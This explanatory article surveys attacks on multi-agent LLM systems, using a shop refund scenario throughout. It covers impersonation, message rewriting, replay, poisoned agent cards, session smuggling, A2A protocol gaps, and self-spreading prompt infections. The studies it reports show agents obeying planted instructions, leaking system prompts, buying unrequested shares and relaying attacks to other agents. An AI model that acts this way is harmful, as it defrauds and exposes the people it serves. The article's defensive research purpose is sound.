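# Cascading compromise in multi-agent LLM systems: malicious agents, forged messages and the defences against them

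## Agents, messages and identities

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together by sending one another messages. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An agent is an LLM run in a loop, with tools (such as a database search or a payment service), some memory, and the ability to send and receive messages. Cascading compromise is the spread of an attacker's influence from one agent to others through their messages, the files they share or the authority they delegate. Businesses already run multi-agent systems in supply chains and financial services, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei's phone assistant can hand long-running jobs to agents inside apps.

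Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems, count a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants may all run on the same underlying model. A single agent that drafts, criticises and checks its own answer in three passes does not qualify, because no output passes from one participant to another. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, note that modern agents often write to one another in free-form language rather than in fixed formats. Agents can also interact without messages, when one changes something in a shared environment that another later reads.

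### A refund request

Suppose a customer sends an online shop a photograph and a complaint that a $90 kettle arrived cracked. The complaint goes to an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. It directs three specialist agents. The order agent can search the shop's sales records. The courier agent belongs to the delivery company and runs on that company's computers. Only the payment agent can move money, and the shop limits it to $200 per refund.

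The orchestrator puts the complaint in a new case file that all of the shop's own agents can read and write. It asks the order agent whether the customer bought the kettle. The order agent finds the sale, replies, and adds the receipt to the file. The orchestrator then delegates to the courier agent the task of finding out what happened to the parcel, by whatever steps that takes. The courier agent replies that the parcel was damaged in transit. The orchestrator notes this in the file and tells the payment agent to refund $90 to the original card. The payment agent reads the message and the file, then calls the payment service, which issues the refund.

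A message between agents belongs to one exchange, but a line in the case file persists and can influence an agent that opens the file a week later. The line can also lose its provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. If the orchestrator writes "damage confirmed" and leaves out that the courier agent supplied the claim, the payment agent sees a fact in the shop's own file instead of a report from an outside company. Yang and colleagues warn that a run can become unsafe even when every exchange is valid on its own, if a summary or handover drops the origin or purpose that a later decision needs.

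It is harder to see how permissions spread from one agent to another. The orchestrator has no access to the payment service, but it can cause a payment by asking the payment agent for one. An attacker who wants the money can therefore influence a source whose messages the payment agent acts on, without breaking into the payment agent itself.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of text, with no separate slot for data. Each time the payment agent runs, the software around the model joins the shop's standing instructions, the orchestrator's message, the contents of the case file and the output of any tool. The model then computes a continuation of the whole sequence. An ordinary program keeps its instructions apart from its data, so the shop's database will not run a customer's complaint as a command, provided the programmer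 passes the complaint in a slot for data.

Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input, and they train models to give the standing instructions priority over text from a tool or a file. But that priority is a learned tendency. The model processes every part in the same computation, and any part can change the output.

This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in an agent's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A delivery note might include a sentence telling the reader to raise the refund, for example. Telling agents to ignore all such sentences would not work in a multi-agent system, because legitimate tasks arrive in the same form. The payment agent is supposed to act on text from the orchestrator. An agent therefore has to read the instructions in its messages to work out which ones it should follow.

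According to Yang and colleagues, an injection may stay local, spread to other participants, persist in shared state, influence a collective decision, or gain authority through delegation. In the shop, an injection stays local if the order agent returns a garbled receipt and nothing else happens. It gains authority if the order agent repeats the planted instruction to the orchestrator, the orchestrator passes it on as its own request, and the payment agent carries it out with a permission that neither of the others holds.

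An infected agent is an originally honest agent that has adopted an attacker's instructions and may pass them on. A malicious member is an agent that was already under an attacker's control when it joined the system. The term "compromised agent" covers both.

Yang and colleagues also caution against treating every failure in a group of agents as a failure of the group. They ask whether the harm would remain if the interaction were removed. If the same poisoned record would have fooled the order agent working alone, with the same result, the failure comes from a weakness that agent already had. If the payment agent sends money only because of what the order agent told it, the interaction is part of the cause.

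### MCP and A2A

Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. When the order agent searches the sales records, its MCP request can contain the name of the search tool and the search terms. According to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents that belong to different owners. The shop's orchestrator could use it to reach the courier agent.

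An A2A exchange starts with the agent card, a file at a fixed web address in which an agent states its identity and skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The client (here the orchestrator) reads the card and sends a message, and the remote agent usually answers by opening a task. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a task has an identifier and moves through a fixed set of states. It can be submitted or working, it can pause for more input or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The remote agent returns the task's output as an "artifact", such as a document or a table.

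The client sees only the card, the states and the artifact. Under the principle of "opaque execution", set out in an early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (2025), agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This lets companies work together without exposing their systems to one another. But as Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABREAK*, a client cannot verify what the remote agent does with the data it receives or how it arrived at its answer. The shop that receives the words "damaged in transit" cannot tell whether the courier agent consulted a scanning log or made them up. The card is no more reliable, since the agent itself declares the skills listed there. Lotfi and colleagues also found eleven flaws in the protocol that remain even when every party follows it exactly.

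### Hashes, keys, signatures and nonces

The shop can check that the card it fetched is the one the delivery company published, using tools that are older than language models and do not depend on them.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two texts that share a hash.

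A key pair is two linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature, a tag that depends on both the key and the exact text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text but can't use that key to create a new signature.

Two copies of an agent card can have the same content but different spacing or field order, which would give them different hashes. The signer therefore puts the card into a standard form, hashes that form and signs the hash. The client puts its own copy into the same standard form and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the card's content, even just the address.

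The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which somewhat overstates what a signature proves. In the second part of *A2A v1.0* (2026), which the same foundation published two weeks later, Ghumare explains more carefully that a signature protects the card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. A fraudster can also sign a card. Signing is optional in A2A, and a card enters the client's model as ordinary text, so its descriptions can contain a prompt injection.

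Agents can sign messages as well as cards. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper on computers that fail, gives a classic statement of what such a signature must achieve. Participant $i$ sends a message $M$ with a tag $S_i(M)$. First, if $i$ is sound, no faulty participant can produce $S_i(M)$. Second, anyone given $M$ and a tag $X$ can determine whether $X = S_i(M)$. The first property never holds absolutely, because a tag is only data and could be guessed, but the designer can make the chance of that as small as needed. The paper assumes nothing about the signatures of faulty participants, who may forge one another's freely.

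Anyone who has seen a valid tag can copy it, a weakness the 1982 paper already noted. If the orchestrator signs "refund $90 to this card" and an attacker records the message, the attacker can send it again the next day and it will still pass the check. This is called replay, the reuse of a genuine old message so that it takes effect a second time or in a new context. Lamport and colleagues proposed appending a sequence number to each value, so that no one has to sign the same message twice. Engineers now often use a nonce, a value that the sender uses only once. The orchestrator puts a fresh nonce in each request before signing it, and the payment agent keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and refuses repeats. The nonce has to be inside the signed text, because otherwise the attacker could replace it with a new one.

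### Byzantine agents and Sybil attacks

A signature ties a message to a key. It doesn't establish how the key's holder will behave or how many keys one party holds. Computer scientists had named both problems long before anyone built agents from language models.

Lamport and colleagues imagined divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. Their generals must agree on a plan, can communicate only by messenger, and may have traitors among them. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while traitors "may do anything they wish". A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. The army then splits, even though each loyal general acts sensibly on what he heard. A Byzantine agent is likewise a participant that may behave in any way, including telling different things to different agents. In the refund system, a Byzantine courier agent might tell the orchestrator that the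 kettle is broken and the delivery company's insurer that it is intact.

A Byzantine participant need not be malicious. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) covers malfunctioning processors and sensors as well as saboteurs, and the term also applies to an agent that is merely confused. The number of such participants a group can tolerate depends on whether messages are signed. Lamport writes in a note on the paper that he first planned to make the generals Albanian, but a colleague pointed out that Albanians might object.

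The other term, *Sybil attack*, comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which credits his colleague Brian Zill with suggesting it. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, where computers run by strangers store files or do calculations for one another. A careful user gives the same job to several machines so that one bad machine does little harm. But the user can tell machines apart only by their *identities*. In such a network an identity may be nothing more than the hash of a public key, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. In a Sybil attack one party poses as many participants, so a user who picks three identities may have picked the same machine three times. If the shop sent doubtful claims to three outside assessors and went with the majority, one fraudster running two of them would decide every case. Douceur argued that Sybil attacks are practically always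 possible without a central authority to vouch for identities.

### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, like a seller who edits the product page that the order agent will read. A user-level attacker uses the system's ordinary inputs, like a customer typing into the complaint form. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, like someone who runs or has taken over the courier agent. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the server that stores the case file or the router that delivers their messages.

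The seller and the customer can only supply text and hope that a model acts on it. Someone who controls the router can change "$90" to "$190" in a message to the payment agent without having to fool the orchestrator. This makes the router an agent-in-the-middle, an intermediary that reads and rewrites messages between honest agents. A member can do the same to any message that passes through it.

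Still, an attacker's position does not determine what the attacker can do. Two attackers who each control one agent may differ in whether they can also write to the shared file, call tools or invite new agents. Yang and colleagues ask that any security claim state these powers along with the position. They add that if agents can create further agents during a run, the share of malicious agents may change, so a promise to withstand, say, one bad agent in four means little unless it defines which agents are counted.

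Proposed defences take five approaches. The first authenticates every agent and message, so that a forged or replayed instruction fails a check before any model acts on it. The second aims to make each agent resistant, using warnings or planted memories of having handled a malicious message safely, so that an attack stops at the agent it reaches. The third, based on work on the Byzantine generals problem, gives several agents the same task so that the sound ones can outvote the faulty ones. The fourth assumes that some agents will inevitably be compromised, so it monitors for infected agents and isolates them before they spread the attack. The fifth requires evidence for every claim an agent makes and limits what each agent may do, so that even a compromised agent can do little damage.

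## How attackers forge, alter and replay messages between agents

The shop's payment agent pays out based on the messages it receives, so an attacker can steal from the shop by sending a message in the orchestrator's name, altering a message in transit, or resending an old one. An outside agent can also join the conversation openly, by getting the orchestrator to hire it, and then do damage as a participant. These attacks require control of different things and exploit different missing checks.

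### Taking another agent's place

Many frameworks for building multi-agent systems give agents no credentials. The software calls whatever program occupies a given step of the workflow and treats the reply as the work of the agent that belongs there. If the orchestrator's first call always goes to the order agent, the system accepts any program that answers that call as the order agent. According to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), the missing check is a cryptographic test that the responding program holds that agent's credential.

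To exploit this, an attacker must control a program that can answer at the right point in the workflow. A failed call can provide the opportunity. If the order agent times out and the orchestrator retries, nothing guarantees that the second call reaches the same program. A substitute that replies in the correct format can then confirm a purchase that never happened.

Bappy and colleagues looked for this weakness in 147 recorded runs from TRAIL, a public collection in which human reviewers had labelled the agents' errors. The agents were answering research questions or fixing software bugs, and nobody was attacking them. In 45 of the runs, agents repeated a tool call after an error without checking that the retry reached the same endpoint. A broader pattern, which the paper classes as silent substitution, appeared in 77. Both patterns give an impostor an opportunity, but some of the cases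 involve only a single agent that failed to check which tool had responded. The broader pattern appeared in 84% of the bug-fixing runs, which used a single agent, and in 44% of the research runs.

The researchers then built a pipeline of ten agents, including a planner, two research agents and several reviewers, and replaced some of them with impostors. In the harshest version, two of three agents working in parallel were impostors. An attack counted as successful if later agents accepted an impostor's output and passed it on. That happened in 76 to 78% of runs, whether the agents used GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5.

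Bappy and colleagues conclude that whether an attack works depends on the structure of the pipeline rather than the choice of model. This is plausible for impersonation, because a model that receives a well-formed reply has little evidence of who wrote it. The paper's formal argument supports the claim less than it appears to, because it defines success as a failed check and leaves the model out of the definition. Impostors also harmed the final answers less than their success rate suggests, apparently because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false output.

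A system can check the sender's account and still have this problem. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026) describes a case in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One agent read every bug report from the public and posted an analysis under the account adk-bot. A second agent, with far more power, edited code whenever an owner, member or collaborator of the project posted a certain command.

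Pillar Security found that a bug report could carry instructions that made the first agent post this command. The gate checked which account had posted it. The account, adk-bot, was genuine and counted as a collaborator, so the second agent acted on the command. An attacker needed only to be able to file a bug report. In tests, Pillar ran code of its choosing on the machine hosting the second agent and copied the bot's access token. Google deleted three workflows in a patch dated 9 June 2026. Pillar's tests produced no evidence that anyone else had used the route. For similar projects, the firm recommends a separate account for each bot and a go-ahead signal that untrusted text cannot produce.

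### Rewriting messages in transit

An agent-in-the-middle can manipulate messages between agents without replacing any of them. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker control over only the messages arriving at one victim agent. It could not control the victim, the other agents, their tools or any other messages. It knew the group's task, but not how the agents were connected or which models they used. The attack works because the victim does not check that the messages it receives match what the other agents sent.

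The attacker places its own language-model agent on the line. Call this agent $A$ and its goal $G$. In round $t$ it intercepts the messages $M^t$ on their way to the victim and writes a new instruction

$$I^t = A(I^{t-1}, M^t, G),$$

where $I^{t-1}$ is the instruction it gave last time. Before writing, it judges from the intercepted messages how far the last instruction advanced the goal, and adjusts. If the other agents objected to something the victim said, the next instruction can answer the objection. The victim then writes to its colleagues in its own name and its usual role, so they receive the attacker's influence from an agent they have every reason to believe.

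An agent's role also limits what an attacker can do through it. An agent that only analyses what a customer wants cannot put malicious code into the finished program, whatever it reads.

He et al. tested attacks with three goals. On multiple-choice science questions, they tried to make the group shift its answer by four letters, for example from B to F. On programming tasks, they tried to get an extra function into the code that scans the names of a user's files. On both kinds of task, they also tried to make the group refuse to help. They connected the agents in four ways and used two common frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. Success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%. Three of the AutoGen results were as follows.

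| How the agents are connected | Wrong answer (biology) | Planted function (code) | Refusal (biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent writes only to the next | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree: lower agents confer, then report upwards | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete: every agent writes to every other | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random links | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

In a chain, the agents after the victim know only what the victim tells them. In the other structures, some agents have honest messages that contradict the victim's, so they can spot a wrong answer and challenge it. But an extra function that leaves the program working is not obvious enough for them to challenge, which is probably why discussion did so little to stop it.

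The apparent safety of a complete network also depends on where the attacker sits. When He and colleagues intercepted messages to the last speaker instead of the second, the rate for wrong answers in that network rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, moving the attack from a lower agent to its parent raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. The rate in the tree fell to 19.5% when the attacker's instructions used the weakest of three levels of persuasion, which varied in tone, claimed expertise and evidence.

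The researchers also attacked two systems that imitate a software company, with agents in the roles of executives and engineers. In MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent they chose. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45 to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, and only the chief technology officer and the programmer take part in writing code.

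All these agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The comparison between models doesn't show what they would be now, because both sides can upgrade. Victim systems resisted better when they used stronger models, but attackers also succeeded more often when they used a stronger model.

### Sending a genuine message again

To replay a message, an attacker needs a copy of it and a way to deliver it. The attacker does not need a key or have to fool a model. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has a partner who controls the shop's message router, and the shop signs its messages but uses no nonces.

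1. The orchestrator signs the request "refund $90 to the original card" and sends it.
2. The router delivers the request and keeps a copy.
3. The payment agent checks the signature, confirms that $90 is below its limit of $200, and pays.
4. The next day, the router delivers the copy.
5. The payment agent makes the same checks on the same text. The signature matches and the amount is below the limit, so it pays another $90.

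None of the checks depends on the date or on what the payment agent has already done, so they give the same result every time. Ten deliveries of the message would cost the shop $900, with each refund inside the limit. The model might notice the repeat if the case file records the first refund. But an orchestrator may resend a request when it gets no reply, so the model could easily mistake a second copy for a routine retry.

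Replaying a message in a new context can be more useful to an attacker. Suppose the courier agent's signed reply reads "the parcel was damaged in transit" and gives no parcel number. The customer now buys a $180 coffee machine, receives it intact and complains that it is broken. When the orchestrator asks about this parcel, the router withholds the courier agent's real answer and delivers the old one. The signature is valid and the words fit the question, but the orchestrator doesn't check which request the message answers. A nonce helps only if the recipient has a record of it, so the router could also send the old reply to another agent that has never seen it.

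An attacker can replay a credential as well as a message. Agents often log in to one another with a bearer token, a string that gives access to whoever presents it. An attacker who copies a token can write new requests until it expires, whereas copying the refund request only lets them repeat that request. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, found that A2A did not enforce an expiry time and that tokens sometimes stayed valid for hours. In their example, an attacker uses a token to repeat a hotel reservation.

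Louck and colleagues compared A2A with two other agent protocols, ACP and CORAL. ACP recommends short-lived tokens but leaves them optional. CORAL's tokens last 24 hours by default, and it uses nonces only in parts of the system, so its payments are better protected than its other exchanges. The researchers tested CORAL and ACP but judged A2A from published literature, so their verdicts on the three protocols are based on different kinds of evidence.

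### Winning tasks with a false agent card

Altering or replaying traffic requires access to it. An attacker without that access can buy a cheap web domain, publish an agent card there and wait for an orchestrator to read it. The attacker can write anything in the card's name, description and skills fields. A card that follows the required format passes A2A's checks whether or not its claims are true.

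*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten ways to abuse these fields. Some are meant to get the agent selected for the task, using invented accuracy figures or instructions to the orchestrator. Others misdescribe the agent, for instance by listing skills that look harmless individually but are dangerous together. The rest hide the manipulation from automatic checks by burying it in irrelevant text or spelling it with lookalike characters.

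Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates prompt injection in A2A systems through instructions placed in an agent's card. A list of approved agents doesn't remove the danger. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, points out that an agent can change its card after others trust it, or copy the name and skills of a respected agent.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read all the cards independently, agreed on 300, and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, at emc2ai.io, reads mostly like ordinary advertising, but one sentence is an instruction to put the company's agent, Einstein, at the top when recommending agents for cryptocurrency.

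Only one of the 310 cards was openly manipulative, which suggests that this was still rare, at least among publicly accessible cards. Lies are harder to count because the two readers judged only the text, and a false claim to translate contracts reads the same as a true one. Some of the 282 cards judged benign may therefore misdescribe their agents. The researchers also did not test whether the sentence would lead an orchestrator to choose Einstein.

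### Slipping instructions into an open session

A malicious remote agent that has been given a task can try to deceive the client more than once, because A2A lets it pause to ask for more input and both agents keep the conversation history. Unit 42 demonstrated this attack in 2025 and called it agent session smuggling. After the client sends a normal request, the remote agent sends extra messages containing its own instructions. It then returns the expected answer, so the task appears to have gone well.

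The attacker must control the remote agent or get the client to connect to one that the attacker controls. Nothing checks the messages in the middle of the session against the task that the client delegated.

Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant as the client and a research assistant as the malicious agent. In the first, the user asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request on. The research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions before delivering the news. In answering them, the financial assistant disclosed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. All 17 log entries between the request and the final answer belong to this exchange.

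In the second demonstration, the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" along with its summary, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The developers' screen showed each step, but an ordinary chat window would have shown only the summary.

This attacker can read each reply and base its next question on it, whereas a malicious document gets one attempt with fixed wording. Signed cards would stop an impostor from posing as the research assistant, but Unit 42 concedes that they would not stop a trusted agent that has been subverted. The team had not seen the technique in real use. It also found no flaw in A2A itself and argued that any protocol that retains conversation history carries the same risk when agents trust one another by default.

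### Attacks that follow every rule

Lotfi and colleagues found flaws in A2A itself in their A2ABreak analysis, published in September 2026. The attacker in their analysis cannot break any cryptography and has logged in properly. It follows every requirement and recommendation in version 1.0 of the specification and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Any attack that still works must therefore exploit something the specification leaves out.

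The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements. Of these, 283 describe how an exchange moves from one state to another, such as a task going from "working" to "completed". From them the researchers built a finite-state machine, a map of all the possible states and the permitted transitions between them. After they removed duplicates, it had 37 states and 76 transitions. They then used a model to search the map for harmful paths that no rule blocks, and tried to refute each one in a further stage.

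Five searches produced 17 candidates, and the automatic stage rejected one. The researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand and removed five more, one because it was a duplicate and four because existing rules already prevented them. That left 11 vulnerabilities, so the automatic results did need human review. The map still helped, because when Claude Opus 4.6 worked from the specification alone, none of the nine attacks it proposed passed the same checks.

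Lotfi and colleagues count a gap in the A2A specification as a vulnerability if it defeats a security goal that the specification states and no rule prevents it. They make an exception only where the omission is clearly deliberate, and a vague reference to implementers doesn't qualify. A reader who thinks a protocol may reasonably leave more of these matters to the people who build the agents would count fewer than 11. The less alarming of the 11 include one in which agents delegate to each other in a circle until all of them are waiting, and another in which a paused task can wait forever.

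The most direct of the three attacks that the paper explains in full lets one client enter another's conversation. A remote agent that serves many clients can keep the history of each conversation under a context identifier. A2A ties every task to the client that created it, but it doesn't tie contexts to clients. Suppose a second shop also uses the courier agent. It logs in under its own name, sends a message with the first shop's context identifier, and leaves the task identifier blank. The courier agent checks only that the context and the task are consistent. Because the message names no task, the check passes, and the agent opens a new task inside the first shop's conversation.

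The second shop gets answers that draw on the first shop's history, which may include customers' details and past approvals. The second shop's messages also stay in that history and can distort the first shop's later tasks. The attacker must know the identifier, which is hard to guess if it is long and random but easy to find if it appears in a log that both parties can read. The gap also exists in working code. In *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, the contributor amit-raut separately reported that version 0.3.25 of the project's Python software kit accepted a context identifier without checking who owned it, and proposed a patch.

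A2A is also vulnerable when a task passes through several agents, because it establishes identity only between neighbours. Each agent can identify its caller but not who started the chain. Say an employee of the shop asks the orchestrator to trace a parcel. The orchestrator delegates the task to the courier agent, which an attacker controls, and the courier agent delegates it to a depot agent. The depot agent needs a login for the shop's shipping account, so it pauses the task and requests authorisation.

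The request goes back up the chain with no record of which agent made it. The orchestrator cannot tell that it came from the depot, and to the employee it appears to come from the shop's own orchestrator. The company that issues the login has no more information than the employee. The credential then passes back down through the courier agent, which can keep a copy and use it later for purposes nobody approved. The protocol would need to carry a verifiable record of who started the chain and who delegated to whom, but it has no field for one.

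The third concerns the skills on an agent card. A malicious agent signs its card correctly and claims expertise in, say, insurance claims for damaged goods. The orchestrator accepts the card and sends the agent the complaint, the photograph and the customer's details. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented assessment, which the payment agent then relies on, and no step produces an error. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party could vouch for each skill, but note that this would not guarantee how the agent behaves once it has the task.

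The researchers wrote formal models of all three attacks and used software to search them for violations. The software found a violation in every model that had only A2A's existing protections, and none after the researchers added the missing check. These results confirm the logic of the attacks but don't measure how often they would succeed against a company's running agents.

Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and delegation problems to A2A's maintainers at the Linux Foundation and proposed fixes. They considered these problems the most severe. The A2A Technical Steering Committee responded, and the researchers say they are working with it to change the specification.

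## How compromise spreads from one agent to others

In a spreading attack, the attacker has to act only at the start, whereas an attacker who replays a refund request has to deliver a message for every refund. Once an agent has adopted the attacker's instructions, it passes them on in its own messages, and the agents that receive them may do the same.

### The infection cycle

If a dishonest seller hides an instruction about refunds in the kettle's product page, that instruction can reach the shop's money in five steps.

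1. **Entry.** The order agent opens the page to check the model number, and the planted text joins the rest of its input.
2. **Adoption.** The order agent treats the text as part of its task. This step can fail, because the model may ignore the text or report it.
3. **Relay.** The order agent includes the instruction in its normal reply to the orchestrator, perhaps reworded as a note on how this product's refunds work.
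4. **Storage.** The orchestrator copies the note into the case file, where it stays after the conversation ends.
5. **Use of another agent's permissions.** The payment agent reads the file and sends the money. The order agent could not have done this itself.

An ordinary prompt injection can end at the second step. If the compromised agent relays the instruction, it reaches agents that never open outside documents, and they receive it from another agent in their own system. An agent can also relay an instruction without adopting it. If the order agent flags the page as suspicious but quotes it in full in a warning, the orchestrator still receives the planted text.

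### When an infection grows and when it dies out

As an invented example, suppose each infected agent sends the malicious instruction to three uninfected agents and then stops. If agents that receive the instruction adopt it 50% of the time, each infection causes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new ones on average, and the tenth step adds about 58 infected agents. If adoption falls to 20%, each infection causes only 0.6 new ones on average, and the infection dies out after reaching an average of 2.5 agents, including the first. Sustained growth requires each infected agent to cause more than one new infection on average, which here means an adoption rate above one in three.

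These figures are averages, and even at 50% adoption, an infection that starts with one agent dies out by chance about 24% of the time, provided the agents decide independently. Agents that run on the same model and read the same text may not, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

An infection that dies out can still cost money. In the shop, the instruction only has to get from the order agent to the orchestrator and then to the payment agent. If those two agents each adopt it 20% of the time, 4% of infections in the order agent lead to a payment. In a system this small, the adoption rate along the path to the payment agent matters more than whether the infection would spread through a large population.

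### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts pictures as well as text. Each agent had an album of pictures and a record of its past chats. In each round, the software paired the agents at random and made one of each pair the questioner. The questioner retrieved a picture from its album and asked its partner about it, and the partner added the picture to its own album.

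The researchers adjusted the pixels of one picture so that the retrieval software tended to select it and agents that saw it tended to produce harmful text. They then put it in one agent's album and took no further action. After about 30 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected.

The paper describes the spread with an equation. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that carry the picture after $t$ rounds. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses the infection in a given round, for example because newer pictures push the altered one out of its album. Then

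$$\frac{dc_t}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, c_t(1-c_t)}{2} - \gamma c_t.$$

The first term represents new infections. Half of the carriers are questioners in any round, and a share $1-c_t$ of their partners are still clean. The second term represents recoveries. When carriers are rare, almost every partner is clean, so the infection grows if $\beta/2$ exceeds $\gamma$ and dies out otherwise. If it grows, the share of carriers settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. For example, with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, 75% of agents end up as carriers, while raising $\gamma$ to 0.4 eliminates the infection.

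This is the same threshold as in the example with three contacts. A carrier infects about $\beta/2$ agents per round and stays infected for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average, so it causes $\beta/(2\gamma)$ new infections in total, and the infection grows if this number is above one. A defender can therefore slow the spread by making agents harder to infect or making them recover faster. But the equation assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, which is rarely true of agents with fixed roles in a business.

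### Prompt Infection

The picture in *Agent Smith* travelled as a file, so no model had to copy it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a text attack that the agents copied themselves. The text had four parts. One told the agent to abandon its task, and another gave it a new one suited to its role and tools. The third was a shared note in which the agents collected information, and the last told the agent to reproduce the whole text for the next agent.

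In the data-theft version, a web reader picks up the text from a page and passes it on. A database agent adds private records to the shared note. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the note to the attacker. The web reader has no access to the records, and the database agent cannot send anything outside the system, so the theft requires all three agents.

The researchers wrote 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages, and ran them through a line of agents that used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tested an attack without the copying instruction. When every agent could read the full message history, copying made scams, malware and false content 209% more effective with GPT-3.5 and raised their success rate by 13.92% with GPT-4o. For data theft among more than three agents, the attack without copying did better by an average of 8.48%, probably because copying made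 an already complicated job harder.

When each agent saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often. The attack ended if a single agent failed to pass on the text. Without copying, the attack seldom compromised more than two agents under these conditions. Copying therefore helps an attacker much more when agents see only part of the history than when they all read one shared conversation.

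Attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 66% of the self-copying attacks that failed against it, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed because the model did nothing, produced an error or garbled the text. This suggests that much of GPT-3.5's apparent resistance was incompetence, and that a more capable model loses this protection unless it also gets better at refusing.

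Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so infecting all ten takes at least four turns. The town of 50 took about 11 turns, only a little over twice as long as the town of ten.

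The infection spread this quickly because the attack text manipulated the model into giving it a high importance score. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, recency and this score. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero, because an instruction that an agent never recalls cannot influence its next conversation.

### CORBA

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *CORBA* (contagious recursive blocking attacks) to stop agents from working. An infected agent keeps repeating the attacker's instruction and passes it to its neighbours, which then do the same. In the shop, the agents would exchange the same useless message while the customer's complaint went unanswered and the shop paid for every call to the model.

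In tests, the attack disrupted AutoGen and Camel under every arrangement of agents tried, as well as an open-ended simulation. The instruction contains nothing obviously harmful, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection. The attack also skips the last step of the infection cycle because it needs no permission beyond the ability to send messages, so the shop's $200 refund limit would not stop it.

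All three demonstrations show how an infection can spread, but they used models that are now far out of date, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Network shape and shared files

In the shop, the order agent and the payment agent both report to the orchestrator. If they never write to each other directly, an infection can only pass between them through the orchestrator. That makes the orchestrator an obvious place for a check, but also the agent whose infection does the most damage. If every agent writes to every other, an infection can bypass any one of them. More connections also bring in more honest messages, though in tests by He and colleagues these messages helped more to expose wrong answers than to expose planted code.

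A shared file connects agents in ways that a map of their messages doesn't show. An infected agent that writes to the file can even reach agents created later.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines spread through the documents that people's assistants write and share. Its largest simulations had 30 people, each with an assistant, and about 190 tasks over 60 time steps. The attack started from three documents held by assistants far apart in the network. The assistants wrote 441 to 658 documents per run, but only 77 to 148 of the 870 possible writer-reader pairs (9 to 17%) had at least one reading between them. A run ended when every assistant was infected or the infection could no longer reach a clean one, which took 51 to 55 steps. Infection through documents can therefore be slow, because it spreads only when someone's task requires an infected file.

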